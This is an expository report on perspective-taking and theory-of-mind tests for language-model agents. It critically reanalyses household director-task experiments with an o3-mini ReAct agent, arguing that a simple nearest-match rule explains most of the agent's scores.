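# Perspective-taking and theory of mind in language-model agents: ignoring what a partner cannot see versus reasoning about what only the partner can see

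## Two things a listener must do when a partner sees different things

Perspective-taking is the ability to work out what another person sees or knows. People rely on it whenever they follow instructions, because speakers choose words to fit what they can see, and the listener may see different things. Psychologists study it with the director task, in which a listener follows instructions to pick out objects from a "director" who cannot see everything the listener sees. In 2025, researchers gave versions of the task to agents built on language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots.

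In a simple case, a director and a listener stand on opposite sides of a tall shelf divided into compartments. The shelf holds a red tie and a blue tie, and the director says, "Pass me the tie." Boards may block the view into each compartment from the director's side, the listener's side, both or neither. Although the request stays the same, the placement of the boards determines which tie the listener should pass and how much thought that takes.

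### Four kinds of place

| Kind of place | Board | Who sees inside | What it asks of the listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | None | Both | Treat the contents as candidates |
| Listener-only | Director's side | The listener | Leave the contents out |
| Director-only | Listener's side | The director | Work out what might be there |
| Closed to both | Both sides | Neither | Consider what the director remembers or believes |

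Suppose first that both ties are in shared compartments. The request is then ambiguous, and considering the director's viewpoint doesn't resolve it, because the director sees the same ties as the listener. The listener has to ask which tie the director means, or guess.

If a board now hides the blue tie from the director, the listener still sees two ties, but the director can only mean the red one. The listener only has to drop the blue tie from the candidates. This is attentional filtering, which means leaving objects that only the listener can see out of consideration when interpreting the director's words. The listener can see everything this requires, both the tie and the board that hides it from the director. Filtering can only remove candidates, so it cannot add a tie that the listener has not seen.

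That limit matters when the blue tie stays in its listener-only compartment and the red tie goes into a compartment with a board on the listener's side. The listener then sees only the blue tie. A careless listener hands it over, while one who filters correctly rules it out and has no candidate left, even though the director asked for a tie. The request makes sense only if the director can see a tie that the listener cannot, so the listener can walk round the shelf to look, or ask. This is hidden-content reasoning, which means forming hypotheses about what a director-only area contains and acting on them.

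The problem is less obvious if the red tie stays in the director-only compartment but the blue one moves to a shared compartment. Filtering now leaves only the blue tie, which fits the director's words, but the director may still mean the red one. The request no longer conflicts with what the listener can see, as it did in the previous arrangement, so the only reason for doubt is that the board has a compartment hidden from the listener. It is debatable whether passing the blue tie is even a mistake, since a considerate director who saw two ties would have named a colour.

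Compartments closed to both people can still matter, because one of them may remember what is inside. A director who put a tie in a box this morning knows, or at least believes, that it is there even with the lid shut.

### Common ground and the egocentric error

The listener in the filtering case relies on common ground, which is what both partners can see or know, and know that they share. If both people can see the red tie but the director thinks a board hides it from the listener, the tie is not in common ground. Newman (1986), in *The Role of Mutual Knowledge in the Development of Perspective Taking*, similarly defines mutual knowledge as knowledge that other people share and that the person who has it assumes they share. On Newman's account, people need to attend to one another's individual mental states only when this ordinary assumption breaks down, as in misunderstandings and deceptions.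 The assumption has also broken down for a listener who has filtered out the only visible tie.

Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, designed the version of the director task that the later agent experiments adapted. A grid of 16 slots stood between the director and the listener, with some of the slots blocked on the director's side. In one arrangement, the listener saw three candles and the director saw only two. The smallest candle was in a blocked slot, so when the director asked for "the small candle", the right choice was the smaller of the two that both people could see. The candles are a little harder than the ties, because the listener has to work out which candles count before the word "small" picks one out. No slot was visible to the director alone, so the task required filtering but not hidden-content reasoning.

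A listener who takes the smallest candle makes an egocentric error, which means choosing an object that fits the instruction from the listener's own view but that the director cannot see. Keysar and colleagues attributed this error to an egocentric heuristic, a tendency to consider objects outside common ground as possible meanings of the director's words. Older theories held that listeners search only among mutually known things from the start. Keysar and colleagues proposed instead that listeners sometimes begin with everything in their own view and then use common ground to correct themselves. When listeners correct themselves in time, both theories predict the same final choice, so counting correct choices cannot distinguish the theories.

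Psychologists also divide visual perspective-taking into Level 1, judging whether someone sees a thing, and Level 2, judging how it looks to them. If a card with the figure 6 lies flat between two people who face each other, each needs Level 1 to know that the other sees the card and Level 2 to know that it looks like a 9 from there. Filtering needs only Level 1, because the listener has to know whether the director can see the blue tie, not how it looks. Hidden-content reasoning does not fit neatly at either level, because a listener can correctly judge that the director sees into a compartment and still not know what the director sees there.

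### When the director is wrong

No request so far has depended on the director being wrong about where a tie is. A false belief is one that does not match reality. The standard test of whether someone understands false beliefs is a short story. Sally puts her marble in a basket and goes out to play. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back for her marble, where will she look first?

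Sally will look for the marble in the basket. Leslie (2000) pointed out that this prediction requires both Sally's desire for the marble and her belief about where it is. The story makes that belief false because, if Anne had left the marble alone, a child could answer correctly by naming its real location, without thinking about Sally's mind. Once Anne has moved it, the marble's real location and Sally's belief lead to different answers.

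The story is supposed to reveal theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and desires to others and use them to predict or interpret behaviour. Premack and Woodruff coined the term in 1978, according to Leslie (1994). *Do Humans Have Two Systems to Track Beliefs and Belief-Like States?* (Apperly and Butterfill, 2009) treats belief as the paradigm case, but its definition also includes desires and intentions, and covers explaining and justifying what people do as well as predicting it.

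The director in the tie scene can also have a false belief. She puts the red tie in a box, closes the lid and leaves the room. While she is out, the listener moves the red tie to a drawer and puts the blue one in the box. She returns, points at the box and says, "Pass me the tie in there." Her words now fit the blue tie, but she wants the red one. Buttelmann (2014) used a similar setup in a helping task for 18-month-olds. The children learned that boxes for blocks held blocks. An experimenter then reached for such a box when it contained a spoon, and the child chose whether to give her a spoon or a block. The right choice depended on whether she knew about the spoon.

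This requires more than either of the listener's earlier tasks. In filtering, the listener knows about an object that the director doesn't. In hidden-content reasoning, the director knows about an object that the listener doesn't, and the listener could find it with the fairly crude reasoning that he should look where she can see and he can't. In the box scene, the listener knows where both ties are and gains nothing by searching. He has to interpret the request using a picture of the room that he knows is wrong.

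Researchers dispute whether filtering draws on theory of mind at all. Keysar and colleagues came to treat the director task as a test of how people use theory of mind in conversation, but Rubio-Fernández (2017) challenged its reliability.

The false-belief story has a similar weakness. Apperly and Butterfill describe a proposal that infants who seem to follow another person's false belief may be using a behavioural rule that people look for things where they last saw them. An infant using this rule would expect Sally to go to the basket without crediting her with any belief. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, stated the general difficulty. Let *A* be the actions that an observer sees and *M* the mental states that a person infers from them, so that *M* = *f*(*A*). A language model given the same actions produces *M′* = *f′*(*A*).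 One can then ask whether *M* = *M′*, meaning that the answers agree, or whether *f* = *f′*, meaning that the model reaches them in the same way. Hu and colleagues compare this with multiplication, where a table of stored products can return the same answers as a person who multiplies, but it would be odd to offer the table as evidence of having learned the person's method. They trace much of the disagreement over whether language models "have" theory of mind to some people asking the first question and others the second. A test score bears directly on whether the answers agree. Learning about the method requires cases in which a simpler rule would give a different answer.

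### An agent that writes thoughts and takes actions

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when a program lets that text have effects. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness. The harness assembles the model's prompt, calls external tools and repeats the cycle in which the model observes, chooses an action and sees the result, without a person guiding each step.

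Many such agents use a scheme called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, which Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). At step *t*, the agent chooses its next action using a policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), where the context *c*ₜ is the record of everything it has observed and done so far. Ordinary actions, such as opening a drawer or picking something up, come from a set *A*. ReAct enlarges this set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language, so writing a sentence also counts as an action. Yao and colleagues call such a sentence a thought. A thought only lengthens the context, to *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, thought), which the model reads before it does anything else. It doesn't change the environment or produce an observation. In the basic loop, the agent writes a thought, takes an action, receives an observation and starts again.

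In the tie scene, the first observation might report a blue tie in a compartment the director cannot see into, and a second compartment blocked by a board on the agent's side. The agent could write that the director must mean some other tie, walk round the shelf, read in the next observation that a red tie is behind the board, and take it. It could also write that it has found a tie and take the blue one. ReAct gives the model a place to reason about the director, but the model has to supply the reasoning.

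*DeReAct* (2026), which adds separate components to check the agent's work and manage its context, still uses plain ReAct as its baseline. The baseline prompt requires exactly one thought and one action per response and forbids planning several steps ahead.

Unlike a child answering a question about Sally, an agent can look behind the board, ask the director which tie she means, or recover after picking up the wrong one. It may therefore finish the task by trial and correction without ever considering the director's view. Its first choice is better evidence of how it interpreted the request than the eventual outcome is.

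### The claim

Annese, Patania and colleagues (2025) reported in *Who Sees What?* that a ReAct agent playing the listener in a simulated household performed attentional filtering flawlessly but failed when a task required genuine belief reasoning. They said this matched a known pattern in human adults.

Later sections test both halves of the claim and the comparison to people. Annese and colleagues apply the phrase "belief reasoning" to imagining what lies in space that only the director can see, which this report calls hidden-content reasoning. The director in their household knows what the target object is and where it is, so the agent never has to work out what a mistaken director would want.

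## The household experiment: seven scenes with a director and a language-model agent

Annese and colleagues based their claim on experiments in a simulated home, where a director asks a language-model agent to fetch an object. The same group had already used this home and the same seven scenes in *PerspAct* (Patania, Annese and colleagues, 2025). *PerspAct* compares an agent that writes out its reasoning with one that does not, while the later study tests whether worked examples help.

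### The simulated home

The home has three locations, with furniture such as a desk, a shelf and drawers. Some objects are inside containers. Each partner sees the location in front of it and any location next to that one, so their views overlap but can differ. The director, who knows where the target is, can't move or fetch anything. The listener, which both papers call the Matcher, can move to another location, open a container, take an object from the location directly in front of it, or ask the director a question.

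The researchers wrote the home in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation for planning problems. A PDDL description lists the facts that hold at the start and, for each action, the conditions it needs and the facts it changes. For example, taking a tie requires the tie to be in front of the listener, and afterwards the listener has it. A fixed template turns the listener's current view into an English description. The agent learns that a tie is in view by reading this description, so it never has to recognise an object or work out a line of sight from a picture.

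In the study by Annese and colleagues, OpenAI's o3-mini played both the director and the listener. Patania and colleagues also used o3-mini as the listener. Their director was an OpenAI model that they gave a fixed prompt and no memory of earlier questions, to keep its answers consistent. OpenAI (2025) released o3-mini on 31 January 2025 as a small, cheap reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. It cannot process images. The research group Epoch AI ranks it 124th of 240 models on its page *o3-mini*, down from second of 91 at its release.

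Annese and colleagues sometimes write "GPT-o3" when they discuss their results, but their method section names o3-mini. OpenAI's model retirement schedule, *Deprecations*, lists o3 as a separate model and gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o3-mini, which makes an exact repeat of the experiment difficult.

*PerspAct* gave the listener short instructions explaining that it was the Matcher, that it had to take the object the director asked about, and that the director could not act and knew only what he saw from his location.

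### How a planner finds the best solution

To work out the best course of action in each scene, both teams used a program called Fast Downward. Helmert (2011), in *The Fast Downward Planning System*, describes it as a planner that starts from the initial state of the world and searches forward through the states that possible actions lead to. Both teams ran it with a search method called A\*, which always continues from the state *n* with the lowest value of

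*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*),

where *g*(*n*) is the cost of reaching that state, here the number of steps so far, and *h*(*n*) is an estimate of the cost still to come. If the estimate is never too high, A\* is certain to find a plan that no other plan beats.

A planner like this works from a complete description of the home, including which object is the target, so it doesn't need to ask questions. Patania and colleagues therefore added an action for asking the director, for scenes where the request stayed ambiguous. They describe the plans as those of a theoretically omniscient agent. The plans solve each scene with the least possible effort, which a listener with a partial view can't always match. For instance, the planner can send the listener straight to a target that the listener can't see.

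### Seven scenes

In four of the scenes, the listener can see the target from the start. The simplest is Base, where both partners see two objects and the director says explicitly which one to take. The listener stands away from both, so it should walk to the named object and take it.

Perspective Taking is the household version of the filtering case with the two ties. The listener is close to two objects that fit the request, but the director can see only one of them. The listener should take that one at once, because it doesn't need to move or ask.

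In Near and Far, both partners see two objects that fit the request, such as a gold shirt and a silver shirt. The listener also sees an area that the director cannot, but this doesn't help because both shirts are in common ground. The listener stands close to the right shirt in Near and close to the wrong one in Far. It cannot tell which scene it is in, so it should ask in both. After the answer, it can take the shirt immediately in Near but has to walk to it first in Far.

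In the remaining scenes, the listener cannot see the target, and each partner sees an area that the other cannot. In Hidden, the listener sees nothing that fits the request. The planner's solution is to go to the target's location and take it, but Patania and colleagues also accept asking the director where it is.

The Distractor scene adds a wrong object close to the listener. In Annese and colleagues' example, the listener sees a red tie that matches the request, but the director cannot see this tie and is asking for another one that the listener cannot see. This is the arrangement in which correctly ruling out objects hidden from the director leaves the listener with no candidate. The best plan is to go to the area that only the director can see and take the tie there.

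In Not That, the listener again sees only the wrong object and stands close to it, but now the director sees it too. Filtering out what the director cannot see therefore does not rule out the object, and the listener's only reason for doubt is that the director can see a place the listener cannot. The best plan is to ask, walk to the target and take it. Patania and colleagues expected the listener to choose wrongly here and designed the scene to test whether it would adjust after the director's feedback.

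### What the agent did

Both teams ran each scene five times. A wrong choice did not end a trial, and Patania and colleagues report that their agents eventually completed every task within the 15-step limit. The main measure is therefore the first object the agent took. The table shows Annese and colleagues' results without worked examples, next to their planner's figures. Steps and questions are averages per trial, and a question counts as a step.

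| Scene | Right object taken first | Steps: agent | Steps: planner | Questions: agent | Questions: planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5 of 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Perspective Taking | 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Near | 5 of 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Far | 1 of 5 | 4.4 | 3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Hidden | 5 of 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Distractor | 2 of 5 | 4.6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Not That | 0 of 5 | 5.8 | 3 | 1.8 | 1 |

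The agent took the right object first in 23 of 35 trials, and all 12 errors came in Far, Distractor and Not That. It matched the planner exactly in Base and Perspective Taking. In Near it finished a step sooner than the planner, because it took the closer shirt without asking and that shirt was the right one. In Hidden it asked one question and made no wrong choice. It needed the most extra steps in Distractor and Not That, where it took 2.6 and 2.8 more than the planner.

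Each scene has only five trials, so one trial changes its score by 20 percentage points. An agent that chose correctly 80% of the time would still get five out of five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). All five trials also use the same layout, so the perfect score in Perspective Taking, the direct evidence for flawless filtering, comes from a single arrangement.

In *PerspAct*, Patania and colleagues compared a ReAct listener with a baseline that answered directly from the current instruction and the state of the home, without writing out thoughts or remembering earlier steps. Both took the right object first in every trial of Base, Perspective Taking, Near and Hidden, and the wrong one in every trial of Far and Not That. The accuracy of their first choices differed only in Distractor, where the ReAct listener was right in two trials out of five and the baseline in none. The ReAct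 listener also needed slightly fewer steps than the baseline in Distractor (5.6 against 6.4) but slightly more in Not That (6.8 against 6.6).

Patania and colleagues report in their abstract that explicit perspective cues and active exploration significantly improved the model's accuracy. In first choices, the improvement was those two trials, and in their discussion they describe the two agents' behaviour as broadly similar. The baseline agent also reasoned, because o3-mini reasons before it answers, so the comparison shows only what written thoughts and a record of earlier steps added.

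The figures in the two papers differ slightly. In every scene, the ReAct agent in *PerspAct* averages exactly one step and one question more than the agent in the table. This would happen if Patania and colleagues had counted the director's opening request as a question, although they do not describe doing so. A different way of counting would not explain the difference in the Far scene, where their agent's first choice was never correct and that of the later agent in the table was correct once.

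The planner's figures differ as well:

| Scene | Planner in *PerspAct* | Planner in the study by Annese and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 step, no question | 2 steps, no question |
| Perspective Taking | 2 steps, 1 question | 1 step, no question |
| Near | 2 steps, no question | 2 steps, 1 question |
| Not That | 2 steps, 1 question | 3 steps, 1 question |

The difference in Base is easy to explain, since the listener starts near the target in *PerspAct* and away from it in the other study. The other differences are harder to explain. Patania and colleagues gave A\* an estimate that can be too high, so it might have returned a plan longer than necessary in Perspective Taking. That cannot explain why their plan for Not That is shorter. For these scenes, how far the agent is from the "optimum" depends partly on which paper's optimum one uses.

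### Worked examples from the planner

Annese and colleagues wanted to know whether the agent would do better after reading good solutions to similar problems. They modified Fast Downward so that it recorded the states and actions it considered on the way to its final plan. The record forms a tree that branches wherever the listener could have done something else. From this tree they extracted three kinds of example:

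- **Goal-directed examples (G-type)** follow the best path from the starting position to the target.
- **Information-seeking examples (E-type)** follow a branch up to the point where the listener learns something new, such as what a container holds.
- **Step-by-step examples (L-type)** take one state at a time and set the best action there against the other actions available.

A ReAct agent alternates thoughts with actions, but a path through the tree contains only actions. The researchers therefore gave o3-mini each path, along with the listener's situation, the objects in view and the goal, and asked it to reconstruct the reasoning. For a step-by-step example, they supplied the correct action and asked the model to explain why to choose it over the alternatives. In an example based on Hidden, the reasoning might be that no tie is in view and that the director can see a part of the home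 that the listener cannot, and the action would be to move there.

The thoughts in these examples are thus justifications that o3-mini wrote for choices the planner had already made. Any reasoning in them about what the director sees or wants came from o3-mini, because the planner did not represent the director as someone with a mind. Annese and colleagues note that the director influenced the planner's plans only indirectly, for instance because the target lay close to the director's position.

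The team made each kind of example in two versions, one from plans that included questions to the director and one from plans that did not, which gave six sets. The agent attempted each scene after receiving examples from the other six scenes. Annese and colleagues call this training, but they also describe it as few-shot exposure, meaning that the examples went into the prompt and the model itself stayed the same.

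The examples changed very little. The agent was already perfect in Base, Perspective Taking, Near and Hidden, and remained so. Across Far, Distractor and Not That, it made three correct first choices in 15 trials without examples, and one or two with them, depending on the set of examples. In Far, it took the wrong shirt first in all 30 trials with examples, including the 15 where the examples contained questions. In Near, it never asked a question with any set of examples, although the planner did.

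Averaged over the six sets of examples, the agent took 3.19 steps and asked 0.98 questions per trial, slightly more than the 3.11 steps and 0.91 questions it needed without examples. Only the step-by-step examples without questions improved on that baseline, with 2.97 steps and 0.83 questions. The whole reduction in steps came from the Not That scene, where the average fell from 5.8 to 4.8 even though the agent's first choice was still wrong every time. The agent asked three fewer questions over 35 trials. Annese and colleagues describe the benefit as slight and inconsistent.

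### Three demands on the listener

Annese and colleagues explain the pattern by separating three demands that a scene can make on a listener.

The simplest is filtering, which they label F1. They say that it relies mainly on selective attention.

F2 is reasoning about hidden content. Annese and colleagues think full theory of mind becomes necessary at F2, and they compare the distinction between F1 and F2 to one reported in brain-imaging research.

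F3 is weighing costs. Keeping track of beliefs, exploring and asking questions all take effort, so the listener has to decide whether to spend it or rely on a quick guess from its own point of view. A small calculation shows what is involved. Suppose a guess is right with probability *p*, a wrong guess costs *c* extra steps to put right, and a question costs *q* steps. Asking first is worthwhile when

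*q* < (1 − *p*)*c*.

If two shirts are equally likely and a question takes one step, the listener should ask whenever a mistake would add more than two steps. The choice was close in the household. The agent averaged 2.7 steps across Near and Far, while the planner, which asked in both, averaged 2.5.

On this account, F1 is enough for Base, Perspective Taking and Near, where every first choice was correct. Distractor, Hidden and Not That also involve F2. F3 causes the errors in Far, where both shirts are in plain view, so the listener doesn't have to imagine anything hidden. Annese and colleagues call the result a triple dissociation, meaning that the three demands affect performance separately.

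Two of the scenes are hard to place in this scheme because Annese and colleagues describe them inconsistently. They list Hidden among the scenes where F2 caused a large drop in accuracy, but they report no errors in that scene. When they describe the scenes, they group Near with Far and Not That as cases that the listener should resolve by asking, but in their discussion they treat Near as a scene that filtering alone can solve.

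### The authors' explanations for the failures

In the planner's solutions, the listener acts only once the director's words pick out a single object. As one explanation for why the model did not learn this principle from the examples, Annese and colleagues suggest that it treats questions as carrying almost no penalty and so "plays safe". The examples also don't show how the planner weighed each plan against the alternatives. A solution to Far shows a question, a walk and the listener holding a shirt, but not why the question was worth a step there and would have been wasted in Base. The team proposes penalising unnecessary questions in future tests.

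Annese and colleagues also point out that the agent has no explicit belief state. Such a state would record, separately from the running text of the ReAct loop, what might be in each unseen place and how likely each possibility is, and the agent would update it after every look or answer. They argue that without this record and a model of costs, the agent falls back on the simple rule "grab the closest match, ask if unsure".

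Patania and colleagues are more forgiving about some of the errors. They say the listener in Not That may be rational to assume that the director means the obvious object within reach, since the listener has no access to the alternatives. They describe Distractor as arguably a joint failure, because the listener overestimates how much the director knows about the listener's surroundings, and the director fails to adapt the request to what the listener can see.

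The remaining explanation is the wording of the prompts. Annese and colleagues suggest that it may not have made it plausible enough that something relevant could be in a place the agent had not explored. The instructions printed in *PerspAct* fit this suggestion, because they mention the limits of the director's view but not the limits of the listener's. An agent given a list of visible objects and a request for one of them may have little reason to think the list is incomplete.

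Another study from the group, *Growing Perspectives* (Patania, Annese and colleagues, 2025), is also relevant, although it was mainly about child development. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite scene descriptions in the voice of a child at one of two stages of development, then gave these descriptions to an o3-mini agent. In the paper's examples, the egocentric child lists some clothes and a closed drawer and says that this is all it sees. The more advanced child says that it doesn't know what is in the drawer and describes what the other person can see. In the two scenes where the listener could move around, the agent failed to complete the task in 30% of trials with the egocentric descriptions and in none with the more advanced ones.

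With five trials per scene, that is three failures in ten against none. The difference also did not depend on the wording about unseen places, since the egocentric version still failed two of ten trials and the other failed none when both received the same neutral description and differed only in the stage of the child they were told to simulate. A direct test of the explanation would run the same scene with two prompts that differ only in whether they mention unexplored places, but none of the three papers includes that comparison.

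## What the household results show when simpler rules are tried

Annese and colleagues explain the agent's scores by three separate demands on the listener: filtering, reasoning about hidden content and weighing costs. A single crude rule, choosing the closest match and asking if unsure, reproduces nearly all of those scores. Annese and colleagues suggest that the agent falls back on this rule, but they use it to explain the agent's failures. The rule also predicts most of the agent's successes, so those successes are weak evidence of perspective-taking.

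The predictions and calculations in this section are this report's own, worked out from the published scene descriptions and scores.

### Three rules in seven scenes

A nearest-match listener ignores the director's view and takes the nearest object it can see that fits the request, searching or asking only if it sees none. A filtering listener rules out every object the director cannot see, then takes the nearest remaining match, and searches or asks if there is none. A full reasoner rules out the same objects but also considers that the target might be in any area that only the director can see, and it asks or looks whenever more than one possibility remains.

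The table shows whether each listener's first choice would be right. The last two columns show how often Annese and colleagues' agent took the right object first, without worked examples and with all six sets combined.

| Scene | Nearest match | Filtering | Full reasoning | Agent, no examples | Agent, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Right | Right | Right | 5 of 5 | 30 of 30 |
| Perspective Taking | Toss-up | Right | Right | 5 of 5 | 30 of 30 |
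| Near | Right | Right | Right | 5 of 5 | 30 of 30 |
| Far | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 of 5 | 0 of 30 |
| Hidden | Right | Right | Right | 5 of 5 | 30 of 30 |
| Distractor | Wrong | Right | Right | 2 of 5 | 9 of 30 |
| Not That | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 of 5 | 1 of 30 |

In the Perspective Taking scene, the listener stands close to both objects, so the nearest-match rule cannot choose between them. In the other six scenes, the rule correctly predicts 27 of the agent's 30 first choices without examples and 170 of 180 with examples. The filtering rule predicts slightly fewer, 26 and 158, and full reasoning predicts far fewer, 18 and 100.

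The nearest-match rule also matches the agent's step counts in the scenes where the agent did well. A listener following the rule would take the shirt in Near in one step. In Hidden, if it asked rather than searched, it would need three steps (ask, walk and take), one of them a question. The agent averaged exactly these figures in both scenes, with every set of examples and with none.

Near and Far differ only in which shirt is closer, yet the agent was always right in Near and almost always wrong in Far. Distance can explain this difference, but filtering cannot, because both partners can see both shirts and so filtering removes neither. Annese and colleagues nevertheless count Near as a success for filtering.

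Annese and colleagues count Hidden among the large drops in accuracy, but its scores are perfect, which also weakens their explanation. The target is outside the listener's view in Hidden, Distractor and Not That, but the agent fails only in the last two, which also put a wrong object within its reach. It also fails in Far, where a wrong object is close by. The errors therefore match the presence of a nearby wrong object more closely than the need to imagine something unseen.

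Hidden may also be easy because the agent has an action for asking. In *Growing Perspectives*, Patania and colleagues point out that this action may itself suggest that the director knows where the object is. An agent that sees no tie and can ask a question needs little reasoning to choose its next step.

### One scene supports the filtering claim

The nearest-match and filtering rules make different predictions only in Perspective Taking and Distractor. The Perspective Taking results favour filtering. A listener choosing at random between the two objects would have a 1 in 32 chance of picking the right one five times in a row.

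But that calculation assumes the model chooses independently each time. The agent's description of the scene comes from a fixed template, so the two objects may well appear in the same order in every run. A model that always picks the first one listed would then be right every time or wrong every time. Its chance of a perfect score would be one in two, and repeating the scene 30 more times wouldn't change that. Swapping which object the director can see, while changing nothing else, would test for this habit.

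Even without such a habit, five runs give only a rough estimate of the agent's underlying success rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formula for error bars is unreliable in small tests. It estimates uncertainty from the variation in the results, so a perfect score gives an error bar of zero width, as if the true rate were certainly 100%.

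An exact method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, asks which true rates could plausibly have produced the result. An agent with success rate *θ* gets five out of five with probability *θ*⁵. For a 95% interval, the lower limit is the rate at which this probability is 2.5%:

*θ*⁵ = 0.025, so *θ* ≈ 0.48.

A score of five out of five is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 48%. Bowyer and colleagues consider the method that gives this limit too cautious and recommend two others, which put the lower limit at about 57% and 54%.

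In the runs without examples, the contrast between the two scenes is also weaker than it looks. The agent was right in seven of the ten runs of Perspective Taking and Distractor, five in one scene and two in the other. If the scenes were equally hard, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in six. The difference is much clearer in the runs with examples, where the scores were 30 of 30 and 9 of 30.

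Repeating the same scene doesn't show how a model would do in other scenes. Bowyer and colleagues describe a similar problem in reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. The passage may be unusually easy for a model, so its answers are not independent evidence of how well it reads. If all 35 runs of Perspective Taking were independent, the exact lower limit would rise to 90%, but it would apply only to that arrangement of objects.

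### The tie that a filter should reject

The Distractor results count against the claim that the agent always ignores objects the director cannot see. The tie beside the agent is one such object, but the agent took it first in most runs, with and without examples. So did both agents that Patania and colleagues tested in *PerspAct*.

A listener can avoid these errors without imagining what lies in hidden space, although Annese and colleagues attribute them to a failure to do so. The filtering listener in the table doesn't consider what might be out of view. It drops the visible tie, finds that nothing is left, and asks. The agent also asked every time in Hidden.

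This makes Distractor a poor scene for separating the two abilities. An agent could choose wrongly because it failed to filter or because it failed to consider the hidden area, and it could choose correctly without considering that area.

The agent may use the director's view to choose between candidates but not to reject the only one it has. It would then prefer the shared object in Perspective Taking but still take the unshared tie in Distractor. Alternatively, it may rule out the tie, find nothing else, and decide that the director must know about the tie after all, since people do know about things they can't currently see. The instructions in *PerspAct* make this second explanation unlikely, however, because they state that the director "only knows what he sees from his location".

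A better test would put the listener-only tie directly in front of the agent and the shared tie one location away. In Perspective Taking both objects are close, so the agent never has to pass over a convenient object for one the director can see.

### What the agent knew about the director's view

To filter, the agent has to know which objects the director can see. The printed instructions don't say where the director is standing, or that someone at one location can also see the next one. The agent would have to get both facts from its descriptions of the scene.

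If the descriptions contained them, the agent had the information to reject the tie in Distractor but usually didn't. If they didn't, the agent had no basis for filtering in any scene, and something else, such as the order of the objects, must explain its perfect score in Perspective Taking.

*Growing Perspectives* gives some reason to doubt that information about the director's view affected the agent much in simple scenes. In its static scenes, the agent completed every run, in an average of 1.75 steps, whether it received the egocentric child's descriptions or the more advanced child's, although only the more advanced ones mentioned what the other person could see. When the researchers also told the agent which developmental stage the description represented, it failed a quarter of the runs with the more advanced version and none with the egocentric one.

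These figures count completed tasks, not first choices, so the agent could have taken a wrong object and recovered. This is unlikely to have happened often, given an average of 1.75 steps, but the study's results can't rule it out.

### Is the shared tie a mistake?

When given no examples, the agent made five of its 12 errors in the Not That scene, but the wrong choice is also easiest to defend there.

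A considerate director who saw two ties would have said which one. A listener who hears only "the tie" can therefore reason that the director probably sees just one, and that it must be the one they can both see. Unlike the defence that Patania and colleagues offer, this argument also applies to a listener who has thought carefully about the hidden area.

A calculation shows how likely a second tie would have to be before a question was worth asking. Let *h* be the probability that the unseen area holds another matching tie, and suppose that, if it does, the director is equally likely to mean either. The visible tie is then wrong with probability *h*/2. If a wrong take costs four extra steps and a question costs one, asking is worthwhile when

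4 × *h*/2 > 1, or *h* > 0.5.

A mistake in the household added about four steps. In Not That, the agent without examples always took the wrong object first and averaged 5.8 steps, about 3.8 more than the two required to walk to the right object and take it. A listener who wants to save steps should therefore ask only if a second tie is more likely than not, and nothing in the printed instructions suggests that it is.

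The director's wording raises the threshold. Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez (2021), in *Quantitative mental state attributions in language understanding*, studied what listeners infer from a speaker's choice of words. They estimated that speakers left out a colour word that the listener needed only about 5.5% of the time. Suppose that a director who sees one tie always says "the tie", and that a director who sees two does so with this probability. After hearing "the tie", the listener should replace *h* with

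*h′* = 0.055*h* / (0.055*h* + 1 − *h*).

If the listener thought there was a 50% chance of a second tie in the hidden area before the director spoke, that chance falls to about 5% afterwards. Asking is worthwhile only if the listener started out about 95% sure that there was a second tie. In practice, people often mention a colour when they don't need to, so its absence is weaker evidence about the number of ties. The threshold is still 89% if speakers use unnecessary colour words about 55% of the time, the average rate that Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez used for their first experiment.

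The household director is far less careful than these speakers. It sees two possible objects in each of Base, Near, Far and Not That, but specifies which one it wants only in Base. If the listener knew that this director left out the necessary detail three times in four, the threshold would fall to about 57%. Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez found that people adjust their inferences after brief experience of how a particular speaker talks. An agent that starts a run without examples has no such experience. Examples from Near and Far might have provided some, but an agent given them still took the wrong object first in 29 of 30 runs of Not That.

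People's decisions to ask don't follow a simple count of steps either. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people scenarios such as a friend saying, "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Participants rated how likely they were to open a cabinet, ask which one held the pots, or do something else. Across the scenarios, the rating for asking was about 20 points out of 100 higher with two possibilities than with one, but a third made no further difference. The rating rose by only four or five points when a mistake would have worse consequences.

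Tsvilodub and colleagues explain such choices with expected regret, the average loss from acting now instead of waiting for full information. In the example with the ties, expected regret is 2*h* steps. Their results suggest that people consider asking as soon as they notice a real ambiguity, and that the size of the loss from a mistake then has a smaller effect.

In Not That, the listener notices an ambiguity only after thinking of the hidden area. In Near, both shirts are visible and the request fits either, but the agent never asked a question in 35 runs. This is a clearer departure from what people tend to do than the errors in Not That. The agent's perfect score in Near depends on the right shirt happening to be the closer one.

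### Is imagining a hidden object theory of mind?

Reasoning about director-only space arguably requires only ordinary uncertainty about the world, rather than the full theory of mind that Annese and colleagues say it requires. Someone looking for lost keys also considers what might be in places out of sight, without thinking about anyone else's mind. A listener who sees no tie in Hidden can search in the same way.

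A stricter definition of theory of mind supports the objection. *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety* summarises two criteria that Quesque and Rossetti proposed in 2020 for any test of the ability. The test must require participants to attribute mental states to others and to keep those states distinct from their own. False-belief stories such as Sally's meet both criteria, but searching an unseen place needn't meet either.

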